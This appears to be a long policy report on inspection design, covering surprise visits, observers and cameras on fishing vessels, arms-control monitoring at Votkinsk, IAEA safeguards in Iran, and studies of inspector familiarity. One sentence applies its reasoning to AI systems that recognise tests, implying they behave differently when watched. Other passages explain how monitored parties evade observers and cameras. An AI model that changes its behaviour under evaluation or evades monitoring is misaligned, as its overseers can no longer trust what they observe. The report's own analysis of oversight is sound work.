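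Suppose that a plant saves 1,000 on each day it skips a precaution. An inspector comes one day in six and always notices if the precaution is missing. The manager cares only about money:

| Fine | Plant knows the dates | Dates are random |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Takes care one day in six | Takes care every day |
| 4,000 | Takes care one day in six | Never takes care |

If inspection dates are random, a plant that skips the precaution faces an expected fine of one-sixth of the full amount each day. A fine of 10,000 works out to about 1,667 a day, which is more than the precaution costs, so the plant complies. A fine of 4,000 works out to only 667 a day, so the plant takes the risk. In this example, surprise improves compliance only if the fine is above 6,000. With the 4,000 fine, known dates work better because the plant still takes the precaution on the days when it is certain to be caught.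 An agency with weak penalties might therefore do more good by announcing visits for the days when a fault would be most dangerous.

The effect of surprise inspections depends on how likely staff think a visit is. A hospital that has just been inspected can expect about 18 months without another visit. If the next one is equally likely to fall in any of the 78 weeks after that, the chance is about 1.3% in the first week and rises with each week that passes without a visit. Staff have the most reason to prepare near the end of that period and the least just after inspectors leave. The Joint Commission could weaken this pattern by returning to a few randomly chosen hospitals within months. It would not need many such visits as long as every hospital knew it might receive one. The same reasoning applies to any overseen party that can tell when it is being examined, including AI systems that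 recognise tests.

Where even a few minutes' notice matters, as with the airflow in a mine, agencies also have to keep people at the site from warning others. At Upper Big Branch, inspectors might have learned more if one had stayed with the dispatcher while the others went underground.

### What surprise costs

An inspector who arrives unannounced may find that the one engineer who understands a machine is on holiday, or that the production line they came to see is not running that day. The inspector can return to a domestic plant the next week, but returning to a foreign plant could mean another long flight and perhaps another visa. If the visa application needs a letter from the plant, the plant would learn of the visit in advance. FDA staff stationed in China and India avoid much of this travel and visa trouble.

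Safety precautions can also limit surprise. A visitor to a mine needs protective equipment and usually a guide, and a visitor to a sterile drug room could contaminate the product. While the inspector gets ready, the workers can prepare too. An agency can shorten this delay by training its inspectors and having them bring their own equipment.

Unannounced visits disrupt work too. Jena called a Joint Commission inspection "an enormous fire drill" and thought it could easily have distracted staff enough to harm patients. Deaths fell instead, so at least in hospitals the disruption seems to be worth it on average.

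The harm that surprise inspections do to cooperation is harder to measure. People who feel that an inspector is trying to catch them out may answer questions narrowly and volunteer nothing, a serious loss to an agency that knows less than the company. Nuclear operators, by contrast, said they discussed technical problems more readily with an inspector they saw every day. An agency can keep some goodwill by inspecting the work unannounced and then agreeing a date for longer conversations with the engineers.

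## Observers and cameras on fishing vessels

Inspectors cannot easily make surprise visits to fishing boats far out at sea, so fisheries agencies rely heavily on logbooks. The skipper records where the boat fished, which fish the crew kept, which they threw back (the discards) and whether they caught any protected animals, such as dolphins, turtles or albatrosses. Scientists use these figures to estimate how many fish are left. An agency can count the fish a boat brings ashore, but discarded fish and drowned dolphins go back into the sea, and without an independent witness the logbook is the only record of them.

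Some logbook errors are accidental. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) cites research on Hawaiian longline boats, which fish with long lines of baited hooks. Crews left out some blue sharks because they were busy, and overcounted blue marlin because they mistook other fish for blue marlin. Accidental errors are unlikely to explain some larger gaps. In an Australian sardine fishery, fishers reported only 1.9% of the dolphin deaths that independent observers recorded over the same period.

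### Human observers

A fisheries observer sails with the crew, keeps a separate record of the catch and often measures fish or takes samples. Before New Zealand introduced cameras, observers covered nearly all fishing in its southern squid fishery but far less of the fishing by small coastal boats, according to Scoop's *NZ Fishing industry supports on board observers*. In *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels*, Bolger (2024) told the country's fisheries minister that small boats have to find space and food for an observer and sometimes leave a crew member behind to make room.

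Observers are under pressure because they may live for weeks with a crew whose income depends on their reports, and they cannot leave until the boat returns to port. Recording a dead sea lion is harder when the observer has to eat dinner with the crew that caught it. Observers also depend on the crew for their safety. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Observer coverage summary* reports that poor watchkeeping on New Zealand vessels disrupted observer coverage between 2021 and 2023. A boat without a proper lookout can run aground or hit another vessel, so the ministry has good reason not to send observers, but this may leave the most carelessly run boats unobserved.

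Emery and colleagues treat it as established that fishers behave differently when an observer is aboard. In one form of this observer effect, the crew may simply fill in the logbook more carefully. In the interview *Geoff Keey and Jeremy Helson*, Keey said inshore boats were five to nine times more likely to report captures with an observer aboard. Keey speaks for Forest & Bird, a conservation group that campaigns on the issue, so the figure needs some caution.

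The crew may also fish differently when an observer is aboard, for instance by avoiding a place where they usually catch seals. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 hauls, with observers present for 1,000 of them. It catches one dolphin per 100 hauls when observed and three per 100 when not. Even observers who missed nothing would count only 10 dolphins, which scales up to an estimate of 100 for the whole fleet, when the fleet actually caught 280.

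### How electronic monitoring works

Electronic monitoring replaces the observer with cameras and sensors that record every trip. British Columbia introduced it in April 2006 for all boats that catch groundfish with hooks or traps, as Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk (2009) describe in *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates*. Sensors on the winch, linked to GPS, show when and where the crew hauls in the gear, and cameras film the catch as it comes over the side.

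New Zealand's boats carry two to four cameras. The skipper can watch the video live in the wheelhouse, but Fisheries New Zealand (2021), the branch of the ministry that runs the programme, owns the footage. The system encrypts the video and sends it over a mobile network to shore, where software matches it to the skipper's electronic logbook. Reviewers then watch a random selection of hauls and write down what they see. In 1News's *Fears for NZ dolphins as commercial fishing vessels going unmonitored* (2024), an official called this a blind review, which presumably means that reviewers don't see the logbook first. Staff then compare the reviewers' notes with the logbook and pass serious discrepancies to compliance officers.

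In British Columbia, the logbook remains the official record of the catch if it passes a check of about 10% of its contents. If it fails, the skipper may have to pay for a review of all the camera footage, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program*. Inspectors also compare the logbook with a count of the fish at the dock.

### Why a small sample can be enough

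Cameras record each haul, and the agency chooses which video to review only after it receives the logbook. A skipper deciding whether to report a dead albatross therefore does not know whether anyone will watch that haul. Observers on 10% of trips see as much of the work as reviewers who watch 10% of the video, but the skipper knows before leaving port which trips will have an observer and can choose to report honestly only on those.

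How likely the agency is to catch a dishonest skipper depends on the reviewers too. *Detecting seabird captures via video observation* describes a trial that put a known number of dummy seabirds on longlines. The main reviewer spotted 88.7% of them in the footage, and several reviews together found 94.3%. If a reviewer with the first success rate watches a random 10% of hauls, each unreported bird has about a 9% chance of coming to light. For a skipper who leaves out several birds, each from a different haul, the chances add up:

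| Birds left out of the logbook | Chance that the reviewer finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 84% |

A skipper who fails to report one bird may not be caught, but one who does it regularly probably will be. If the first discovery leads to a review of all the footage, the review will also expose most of the other omissions, so the penalty can be much larger than it would be for a single bird.

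The sample is much less useful for counting rare events directly. If a fleet catches 15 dolphins a year, a random 10% of the footage will contain one or two on average, too few for a reliable estimate. The agency still needs the skippers' own count, and uses the sample to give skippers a reason to report honestly.

Some evidence suggests that cameras improve fishers' reporting even on hauls nobody reviews. *Protected species capture interactions* (2023) compared ways of counting black petrels, a threatened seabird, caught on New Zealand longlines. When cameras were running, fishers' reports matched the estimated captures reasonably well, even if nobody had assessed the video. With neither a camera nor an observer, the reports fell below the estimates, although the estimates seem to have been too high.

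Agencies differ on how much footage to review. New Zealand reviews at least 5% of each vessel's footage and Australia aims for 10% of each vessel's hauls, while The Nature Conservancy's *Accurately estimating catch* (2025) recommends at least 20%. The group also wants independent monitoring of every vessel. Monitoring every vessel matters more than the exact percentage, because reviewing a sample can deter omissions only in reports of work that the cameras recorded.

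### Australian logbooks before and after cameras

On 1 July 2015, the Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) introduced cameras in a longline fishery for tuna and swordfish off the east coast and a net fishery for gummy shark in the south-east. It began auditing logbooks against the footage and telling skippers the results. Emery and colleagues compared the logbooks from the first two years with those from the previous six. They used only the 28 longliners and 16 net boats that had fished in all eight years, so that boats joining or leaving could not distort the comparison.

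| Animals in the logbooks | Before cameras | After cameras | Approximate rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtles, per million hooks | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Seabirds, per million hooks | 0.6 | 5.4 | 9 times |
| Seals and sea lions, per 1,000 km of net | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 times |
| Dolphins, per 1,000 km of net | 0.2 | 2.2 | 11 times |

The longliners also reported throwing back about twice as many tuna and other target fish as before, but the catch they reported keeping did not rise significantly. This pattern would be expected if the cameras had changed what skippers recorded rather than how they fished, because the authorities already checked landed fish at the dock and skippers had little to gain by misreporting them. Turtles and dolphins also breed too slowly for their numbers to multiply within two years.

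The study did not compare these boats with similar boats without cameras, so it cannot rule out that animals moved into the fishing grounds or that crews changed how they fished. But other details also suggest that crews changed what they reported. On the net boats, reports of marine mammals rose sharply while reports of most discarded fish did not. AFMA had told these crews that it cared most about dolphins and sea lions, and six months after the cameras arrived it said it would tolerate incomplete figures for discards.

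A pilot project in the Pacific island state of Palau found no significant difference between the logbooks of longliners with cameras and those without. The project did not randomly audit logbooks or give feedback to vessels. Emery and colleagues therefore attribute Australia's results partly to its audits. The two fleets differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a camera has little effect on a skipper who does not expect anyone to compare the video with the logbook.

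Logbooks were still partly inaccurate on boats with cameras. Emery, Noriega and Parsa (2023), in *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*, found that net boats' logbooks generally agreed well with the video on fish the crews kept, but less well on discards, and that some boats reported much more accurately than others.

### New Zealand's reported captures

New Zealand began its main rollout in August 2023. The ministry compared what vessels reported once they had cameras with what the same vessels had reported since 2018. Bolger gave the first figures in February 2024, and the New Zealand Sport Fishing Council (2024) reproduced an update from April:

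| Fishers' reports | Change by February 2024 | Change by April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin captures | 2.5 times | 6.8 times |
| Albatross interactions | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| Volume of discarded fish | Up 30% | Up 46% |
| Number of species in discards | Up 70% | Up 210% |

The dolphin figure nearly tripled in two months, probably because dolphin captures are so rare that a few more can change the ratio a lot. It later settled at around six, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*. The albatross figure was steadier.

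These numbers came from the fishers, not the footage, as Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024) pointed out. A fleet that catches 70 dolphins in each period but reports 10 before cameras and 68 afterwards would show a 6.8-fold rise in reported captures with no change in actual captures. Actual captures might even fall while reports rise, if crews who know they are on film take more care to avoid dolphins.

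A rise in reported captures can still partly reflect a real increase. Reported captures of fur seals went from 137 to 247 between two quarters of 2024. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Quarterly update for July to September 2024* mentions better reporting, but also the peak of the hoki trawling season and a growing seal population. To separate these causes, the ministry would need an independent estimate of captures from before the cameras, such as one based on trips with observers, though data from those trips have their own biases.

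By February 2024 reviewers had watched about 2,100 fishing events, roughly 30% of those recorded, and referred 41 of them (1.9%) to compliance officers. Most skippers, at least once they had cameras, therefore left out nothing that reviewers thought serious enough to refer, but some still made serious omissions. Vessels caught eight Hector's dolphins, an endangered species, in 2025, and one was discovered only through video, according to *Fisheries New Zealand reports second highest levels Hector's dolphin bycatch decade*. The omission led to a fine.

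### Cost and missing footage

Cameras are usually cheaper than putting an observer on every trip. In British Columbia, monitoring with a partial video audit cost about 200 Canadian dollars per day at sea. Reviewing all the video would have raised that cost by about 150%, and using observers by about 300%, according to slides by Stebbins (2011) for a company that sells such monitoring.

The industry still considers New Zealand's programme expensive. Bolger forecast running costs of NZ$15.3 million a year, or about NZ$60,000 for each of the 255 vessels expected at the time. The old level of observer coverage would have cost up to NZ$5 million, but it left most inshore trips unwatched. Reviewing footage accounts for only about NZ$2.6 million of the forecast, so reviewing less would save little. The ministry would do better to look for savings in storage and equipment.

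Spray on the lens made reviewers miss some of the dummy seabirds. A crew can also dirty a lens on purpose or handle a dead animal out of view. Cameras also break down, and early in New Zealand's rollout, six vessels had temporary exemptions because of installation problems. Even a short failure can matter, because a crew can cut a dolphin out of a net in a few minutes. A skipper who can choose when the camera fails could hide every capture in a season. Agencies therefore need to look at when cameras fail as well as how often. They could require a boat with a broken camera to carry an observer or return to port.

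### Privacy and control of the footage

Some fishers live aboard for months, so cameras on the vessel film them where they live as well as where they work. Mark Ngata, general manager of the fishing company Moana New Zealand, told members of parliament that the public should not see the footage because his crews needed privacy. He was open to an independent officer of Parliament reviewing it, RNZ reported in *Olympian Blair Tuke calls on government to scrap Fisheries legislation* (2026).

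Recording only some activities can meet part of this objection. Since 18 December 2025, New Zealand's cameras have had to run while vessels fish, sort the catch or travel to and from fishing grounds, but not while they drift or lie at anchor, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries (2025). A skipper could switch off the cameras and falsely claim to be drifting, but the ministry can check for this in the position data that every commercial vessel must send.

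The government also wanted to restrict who could see the footage. A bill from the fisheries minister, Shane Jones, would have exempted the footage from the Official Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It would also have set a maximum fine of NZ$50,000 for people who received footage from the ministry and leaked it. Jones called the cameras "state surveillance" of people at work and said activists would use the video to smear the industry. Justice officials considered the fine unreasonable and suggested NZ$5,000 to NZ$10,000, according to RNZ's *Fisheries Minister Shane Jones overrode official advice for fines* (2026). The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about official secrecy, opposed the exemption.

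The privacy concern is reasonable, but it doesn't require a blanket exemption. Existing law allows officials to withhold footage to protect privacy or trade secrets, or to release a summary instead. If nobody outside the ministry can see the video, nobody outside can check whether the ministry acts on it. An independent reviewer of the kind Ngata was willing to consider could check this without publishing footage of crews' daily lives.

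In June 2026 a parliamentary committee learned that the bill would not advance before that year's election, according to Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026). By October the two larger governing parties' support for it had disappeared, Waiheke Gulf News reported in *Bottom trawling rises to the surface*. People can still request footage under the existing law unless the next parliament revives the plan.

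In Australia, the rise in reported captures after 2015 let AFMA review and amend its measures for protecting these animals, according to EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring*. AFMA had phased out observers in both fisheries when it brought in cameras, but from September 2017 it put observers back on boats in the shark fishery, mainly to collect samples that show the age of the fish.

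## Inspectors at missile factories and nuclear sites whose owners keep secrets

The owners of missile factories and uranium plants have dangerous secrets to protect, sometimes from inspectors who work for a rival state. They therefore insist on managed access, with agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection's purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out a very detailed version in 1987, when each agreed to let the other station inspectors at the gate of a missile plant.

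### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, which workers were still assembling at Votkinsk, a closed city northeast of Moscow. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave inside an SS-25 canister. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so an inspector who could measure that stage could tell the missiles apart.

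The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors watch the gate day and night for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. In return, up to 30 Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Both teams arrived on 2 July 1988.

Any vehicle that could hold a banned missile had to leave through a single gate, and the host had to declare large shipments before they reached it. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reproduces, set out what inspectors could do next:

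| Shipment | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| Too small or too light to hold a banned missile | Weigh and measure the vehicle |
| Large, but declared to hold no missile | Look inside the vehicle; the host had to prove that any large container or covered object was not a banned missile |
| Declared to hold a missile | Weigh and measure the canister, and take an image of its contents |
| Up to eight declared missiles a year | Have the canister opened and measure the missile's stages without taking it out |

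The inspectors chose which eight canisters to open each year, so the Soviets could not make sure in advance that those eight held only permitted missiles. But if the plant had shipped 80 missiles a year, for example, a single hidden SS-20 would have had only a 10% chance of being among the eight. The Americans therefore considered imaging essential, and their X-ray system, CargoScan, could check every missile.

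The Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, had a simpler job. They used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether cargo was larger than the Pershing II's first stage, at first 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. FAS puts the plant's traffic at 400 to 500 vehicles a week. The United States did not assemble a missile that could disguise a banned one, and it offered Magna mainly for reciprocity. Reciprocity still gave both governments a reason to treat inspectors well. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues at Magna, and the American commanders flew there to see for themselves.

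Resident inspectors at Votkinsk had less freedom than those at an American nuclear power plant. In a letter that FAS reproduces, Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who also took 12-hour inspection shifts, described 30 people confined to about 2.5 acres. They had to ask 24 hours ahead to go out, their hosts often refused, and an escort went with them when they were allowed out. They could still make friends with their hosts, but familiarity could affect the result less because inspectors read measurements, such as 3.07 metres, off a screen. The American team leaders also changed every month or two, although several came back for later turns.

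### The X-ray dispute

CargoScan took much longer to set up than the gates and cameras. The Soviets had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures, and construction continued into the treaty's second year. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that covered almost every aspect of monitoring at the gates. The Americans installed the X-ray equipment in January 1990 and declared it ready in February. Soviet officials disagreed, questioning the storage of its magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. According to The Moscow Times (2015), the Soviets were also still getting used to having 30 Americans at the gate of one of their most secret factories.

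On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The American commander, Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused to move it into the scanner. Both sides agreed to park it in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly for more than a week. On 9 March the Soviets announced that it was leaving. Peterson objected, had photographs taken and used his right to have the canister opened. Later that day two more missiles left after inspection by hand, without a scan.

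The American inspectors could not stop the missiles from leaving. Opening the canister was a good substitute check for one missile, but the treaty allowed only eight openings a year, and three missiles had left in a day. The Americans could soon have run out of openings if the dispute had continued.

The U.S. Secretary of State, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and each government sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts spent five days on the equipment and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the scanner less useful. The scanner was working by the end of March. The two countries had already settled many practical problems from both gates through the Special Verification Commission, their permanent body in Geneva.

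It helped that both governments wanted the treaty to work and were negotiating another one, on strategic missiles. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, finds that success in resolving such disputes often depended more on politics than on technique. The experts at Votkinsk could fix the procedures because their governments had sent them there to do so.

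The American mission lasted 13 years, according to The Moscow Times (2012), and ended in 2001 because the treaty's time limit on monitoring ran out. It could have ended earlier if the Soviets had gone 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled banned ones. The ban itself had no end date and remained in force after the inspectors left the gate.

### Asking a narrow question

Votkinsk shows how managed access can work. The two governments reduced a broad worry, that the Soviets might keep making banned missiles, to a question about the length of one part. They gave the inspectors several ways to answer it and kept the rest of the factory closed. This let the Americans check what was in a canister while the Soviets kept their production methods secret.

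The same protocol applied this idea to short-notice inspections at other missile sites. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice before landing in the country, but normally waited at least four hours after landing to name the site. The host then had an hour to stop missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Only the host could take photographs, at the inspectors' request. It used the inspectors' instant camera, which made two prints, one for each side.

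Hosts can also have some choice in how they answer inspectors' questions. FAS says that under START, the later treaty on strategic missiles, an escort could resolve questions about a container by measuring it, opening it or removing its contents. This protects secrets better than letting inspectors choose, provided every option would expose a banned missile.

Inspectors who are limited to one question can miss violations outside it. Those at Votkinsk could not tell if workers were storing SS-20 parts inside the plant, or if another factory was making complete missiles. Short-notice inspections helped with declared sites, but a secret factory would not have been on the list of sites to inspect.

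### How the IAEA keeps track of uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a much broader task, because a state could divert nuclear material at many sites over many years. The state first declares what material it has and where it is. Inspectors weigh containers and analyse samples to check the declaration. They then attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and leave cameras to record what happens between visits. If the seals are intact and the recordings are complete, inspectors do not have to measure everything again.

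Inspectors use scheduled visits to keep the accounts of nuclear material up to date. Short-notice visits make it riskier to move material in between. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloth to collect dust. Laboratories can find tiny uranium particles in the dust and measure how enriched they are, so inspectors may learn what a plant was doing even after staff have removed the equipment.

These methods mostly covered sites that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared material. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that adopt it must declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and workshops that make centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The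 protocol also allows managed access, which lets a plant hide a commercial design as long as inspectors can still check for undeclared nuclear work.

### Why a gap is hard to repair

The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for its unbroken record of where nuclear material is and what has happened to it. If cameras stop or inspectors cannot return for long enough, the agency can no longer be sure the record is right. The Financial Express article *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* notes that confidence in the inventories falls the longer the interruption lasts.

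When inspectors are let back in, they can measure the material they find but can't directly check what happened while they were away. Suppose a state had 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before a war and shows them 400 kilograms afterwards. The other 40 kilograms could be under rubble or in a secret workshop. Even if the state shows them all 440 kilograms, it may have made more from its less enriched uranium. The inspectors would also have to account for that uranium and for the centrifuges that could have enriched it.

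IAEA inspectors can ask for the plant's own records of the months without camera footage, but the agency used cameras so that it would not have to rely on those records. Dust samples may contradict a false record, though they cannot show exactly how many kilograms someone moved. After missing a week, an inspector at a power station can usually check the pump the next week, but an IAEA inspector must also ask whether all the uranium is still there.

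### Iran

Well before the war, Iran limited monitoring that it had previously allowed the IAEA to do. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned in a statement quoted by Crisis Group that Iran was seriously weakening continuity of knowledge by not letting the agency reach its monitoring equipment. In 2022 Iran removed cameras the agency had been using to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors still visited Iranian facilities almost every day until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

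On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and they never went. According to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Diplomats suspect that it is in a network of tunnels. Satellites have photographed vehicles near the tunnels, but the pictures cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

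The United States also bombed three sites, on 22 June. The IAEA had stopped inspections when the attacks began, and at the end of the month it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. These events are described in the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iranian state media's Press TV reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, argues that blaming his country for the disruption reverses cause and effect.

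He has a point about how the gap began, but Iran has since helped to prolong it. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi reported in an IAEA (2025) statement. In September Iran had agreed in Cairo to procedures for inspecting the rest. By 12 November it had done nothing to carry them out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and on 20 November it declared the agreement over. A second war began in February 2026. In June the IAEA expected to resume inspections after a preliminary peace agreement, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspectors had still not reached the bombed sites by 19 November, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

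The November report says that the IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency also does not know where 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material is. Since February its inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they visited in September. The agency is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". As Tabnak points out, this is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything. Inspectors have not seen the storage room, which would be some evidence of diversion if it were empty.

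The agency insists that Iran cannot suspend its legal duty to accept inspections. It can do little to enforce that duty, and in September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Russia and China can veto resolutions there. In November they joined Iran in arguing that inspections could fully resume only after attacks and threats ended and Iran received guarantees, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

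### When the evidence is the secret

The Soviets could reveal the length of a missile stage because it was not much of a secret. Iran's most sensitive secret may be where its uranium is, and inspectors cannot check the uranium without going there. An enemy could use its location to choose targets. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and military action has followed IAEA findings twice. Iran also said that a $20 million US reward for information about its nuclear work might encourage inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that the inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

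Iran's fear of leaks is reasonable, since two countries have bombed it, but the fear does not show that Iran is honest, because a government hiding a weapons programme would make the same complaint. Managed access could reduce the fear. The IAEA's board has asked for reports that include where Iran stores its uranium. It could instead accept reports of the quantities and let only a few inspectors know the locations. Fewer people could then leak them, though Iran would still have to trust those few. Grossi has suggested gradual steps towards normal inspections, which could start with places whose location is already public. These steps would restore some contact but would not account for uranium that Iran had moved elsewhere.

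Inspectors confirming that an object is a real nuclear warhead have a similar problem, because the radiation that identifies it can also reveal its design. AI companies face a milder version when they redact trade secrets from outside evaluators' reports. For warheads, engineers have proposed a sealed instrument that measures the radiation, compares it with a reference and shows only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the instrument stores nothing else, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged the light. The two sides could build several identical instruments, pick one at random for the inspection and take another apart to check it. But the inspector would still need good evidence that the reference came from a real warhead.

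## What studies have measured about familiarity, pay and capture

Most inspectors have to judge whether a worn part or a careless record is bad enough to report, unlike the inspectors at Votkinsk, who read lengths off a screen. The main objection to stationing inspectors at one site is that they will become more lenient. Researchers have tested parts of this objection, but mostly on inspectors who visit a site rather than work there, so the results apply to residents only indirectly.

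### Four reasons to let a fault pass

An inspector may sympathise with the people at a site. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) describes a government inquiry into offshore oil inspections after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Platform staff had reportedly tried to discourage inspectors with remarks such as "my wife is sick, and I'll lose my job". These inspectors flew in by helicopter, so an inspector can feel sorry for someone without daily contact.

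A habituated inspector means to report everything but no longer sees some faults as faults. An inspector may also hope for a job with the company. One offshore inspector was negotiating a job with his future employer while he inspected its platforms. Finally, the company may pay the inspector directly, as many factories pay their auditors.

Habituation makes an inspector less likely to recognise a fault, while the other three make an inspector less likely to report it. Rotating inspectors between sites should reduce both sympathy and habituation, but an inspector who wants to work in the industry can meet another possible employer at the next site. Paying inspectors from an independent source removes one conflict of interest but doesn't reduce habituation.

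### Going back to the same site

Clothing brands and other buyers hire "social auditors" to check whether suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. All came from one large auditing company. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. Audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations, so the difference is about one violation for every three or four audits.

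Factories' ordinary improvement between visits should not explain the 4% difference. Auditors found 2.8 fewer violations, on average, at a factory's fourth audit than at its first, but Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. The company also assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that returning auditors went to better factories. The study cannot show why returning auditors reported fewer violations. They might have liked the managers, or they might have checked last year's problems and missed new ones.

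Auditing experience had the opposite effect. Teams reported more violations when their longest-serving member had spent more years at the auditing company, though each extra year added less. Each additional training course taken by the best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations. Auditors therefore seem to get better at auditing in general but slightly less useful at any one factory. This favours moving experienced inspectors between sites over replacing them with new ones.

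Violation counts still leave some doubt about whether the auditor or the factory has changed. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoided this problem by testing whether inspection results predicted later recalls, using data on 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants over seven years and 2,863 product recalls. The results of an investigator's first visit to a plant were "highly predictive" of later recalls, Ball said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). Results from repeat visits were much less predictive.

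The risk of a recall also rose when the same investigator came back, whatever the result of the inspection. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk was 57% higher after an investigator's third audit. Siemsen suggested in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that a plant may relax its standards once its managers know the investigator. In Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), Shah blamed both "overly familiar relationships" and complacency, so the study does not separate the two.

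There are two reasons for caution about the 57% figure. According to the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), 1,285 of the inspections were an investigator's second visit to a plant, but only 285 were a third or later visit. And the estimate would be too high if the FDA tended to send the same investigator back to troubled plants.

*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, claimed that rotating inspectors could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%. The estimate is a projection from past inspections, not the result of a trial. The two numbers match only roughly, since 20% of the roughly 409 recalls a year in the data is about 82.

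In October 2003 the offshore regulator closed its inspection office in Corpus Christi, Texas, and began running all inspections in that area from Lake Jackson, farther up the coast. Platforms in the combined district then got inspectors who had visited them less often, while the rest of the Gulf of Mexico kept its old arrangements. An early version of *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013), by Muehlenbachs and colleagues, treated this as a natural experiment and compared the two groups of platforms before and after the closure. The less familiar inspectors imposed stricter penalties, but spills, injuries and other incidents did not change significantly over the following six or twelve months.

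This is the most direct test of familiarity, but the average inspection team in the combined district also grew after the closure, from 1.15 inspectors to 1.36, and larger teams impose stricter penalties too. A 2015 revision of the paper left the familiarity test out of its main results.

### Inspecting in company

That revision concentrates on team size, which is hard to study because a regulator may send more inspectors to the platforms it worries about most. Muehlenbachs and colleagues addressed this problem by using variation in the weather. Inspectors chose the day's platforms before they went to the airport. If strong winds then closed part of the district to helicopters, inspectors who could not reach their own platforms joined colleagues bound for calmer areas. Teams were therefore larger on days when the wind varied widely across the district, for reasons unrelated to the platforms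 they visited.

The study covered 2,008 inspections from the Lake Jackson office between October 2003 and September 2010. An additional inspector led to 0.25 more "facility shut-ins" per inspection, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.48. A shut-in stops all production until the company fixes the problem, and can cost a large platform over $900,000 a day. The average inspection produced 0.034 shut-ins, so even the low end of the interval would be a large increase. In a simpler comparison that did not use the weather, the clearest increase was from two inspectors to three, though only 103 inspections had three or more.

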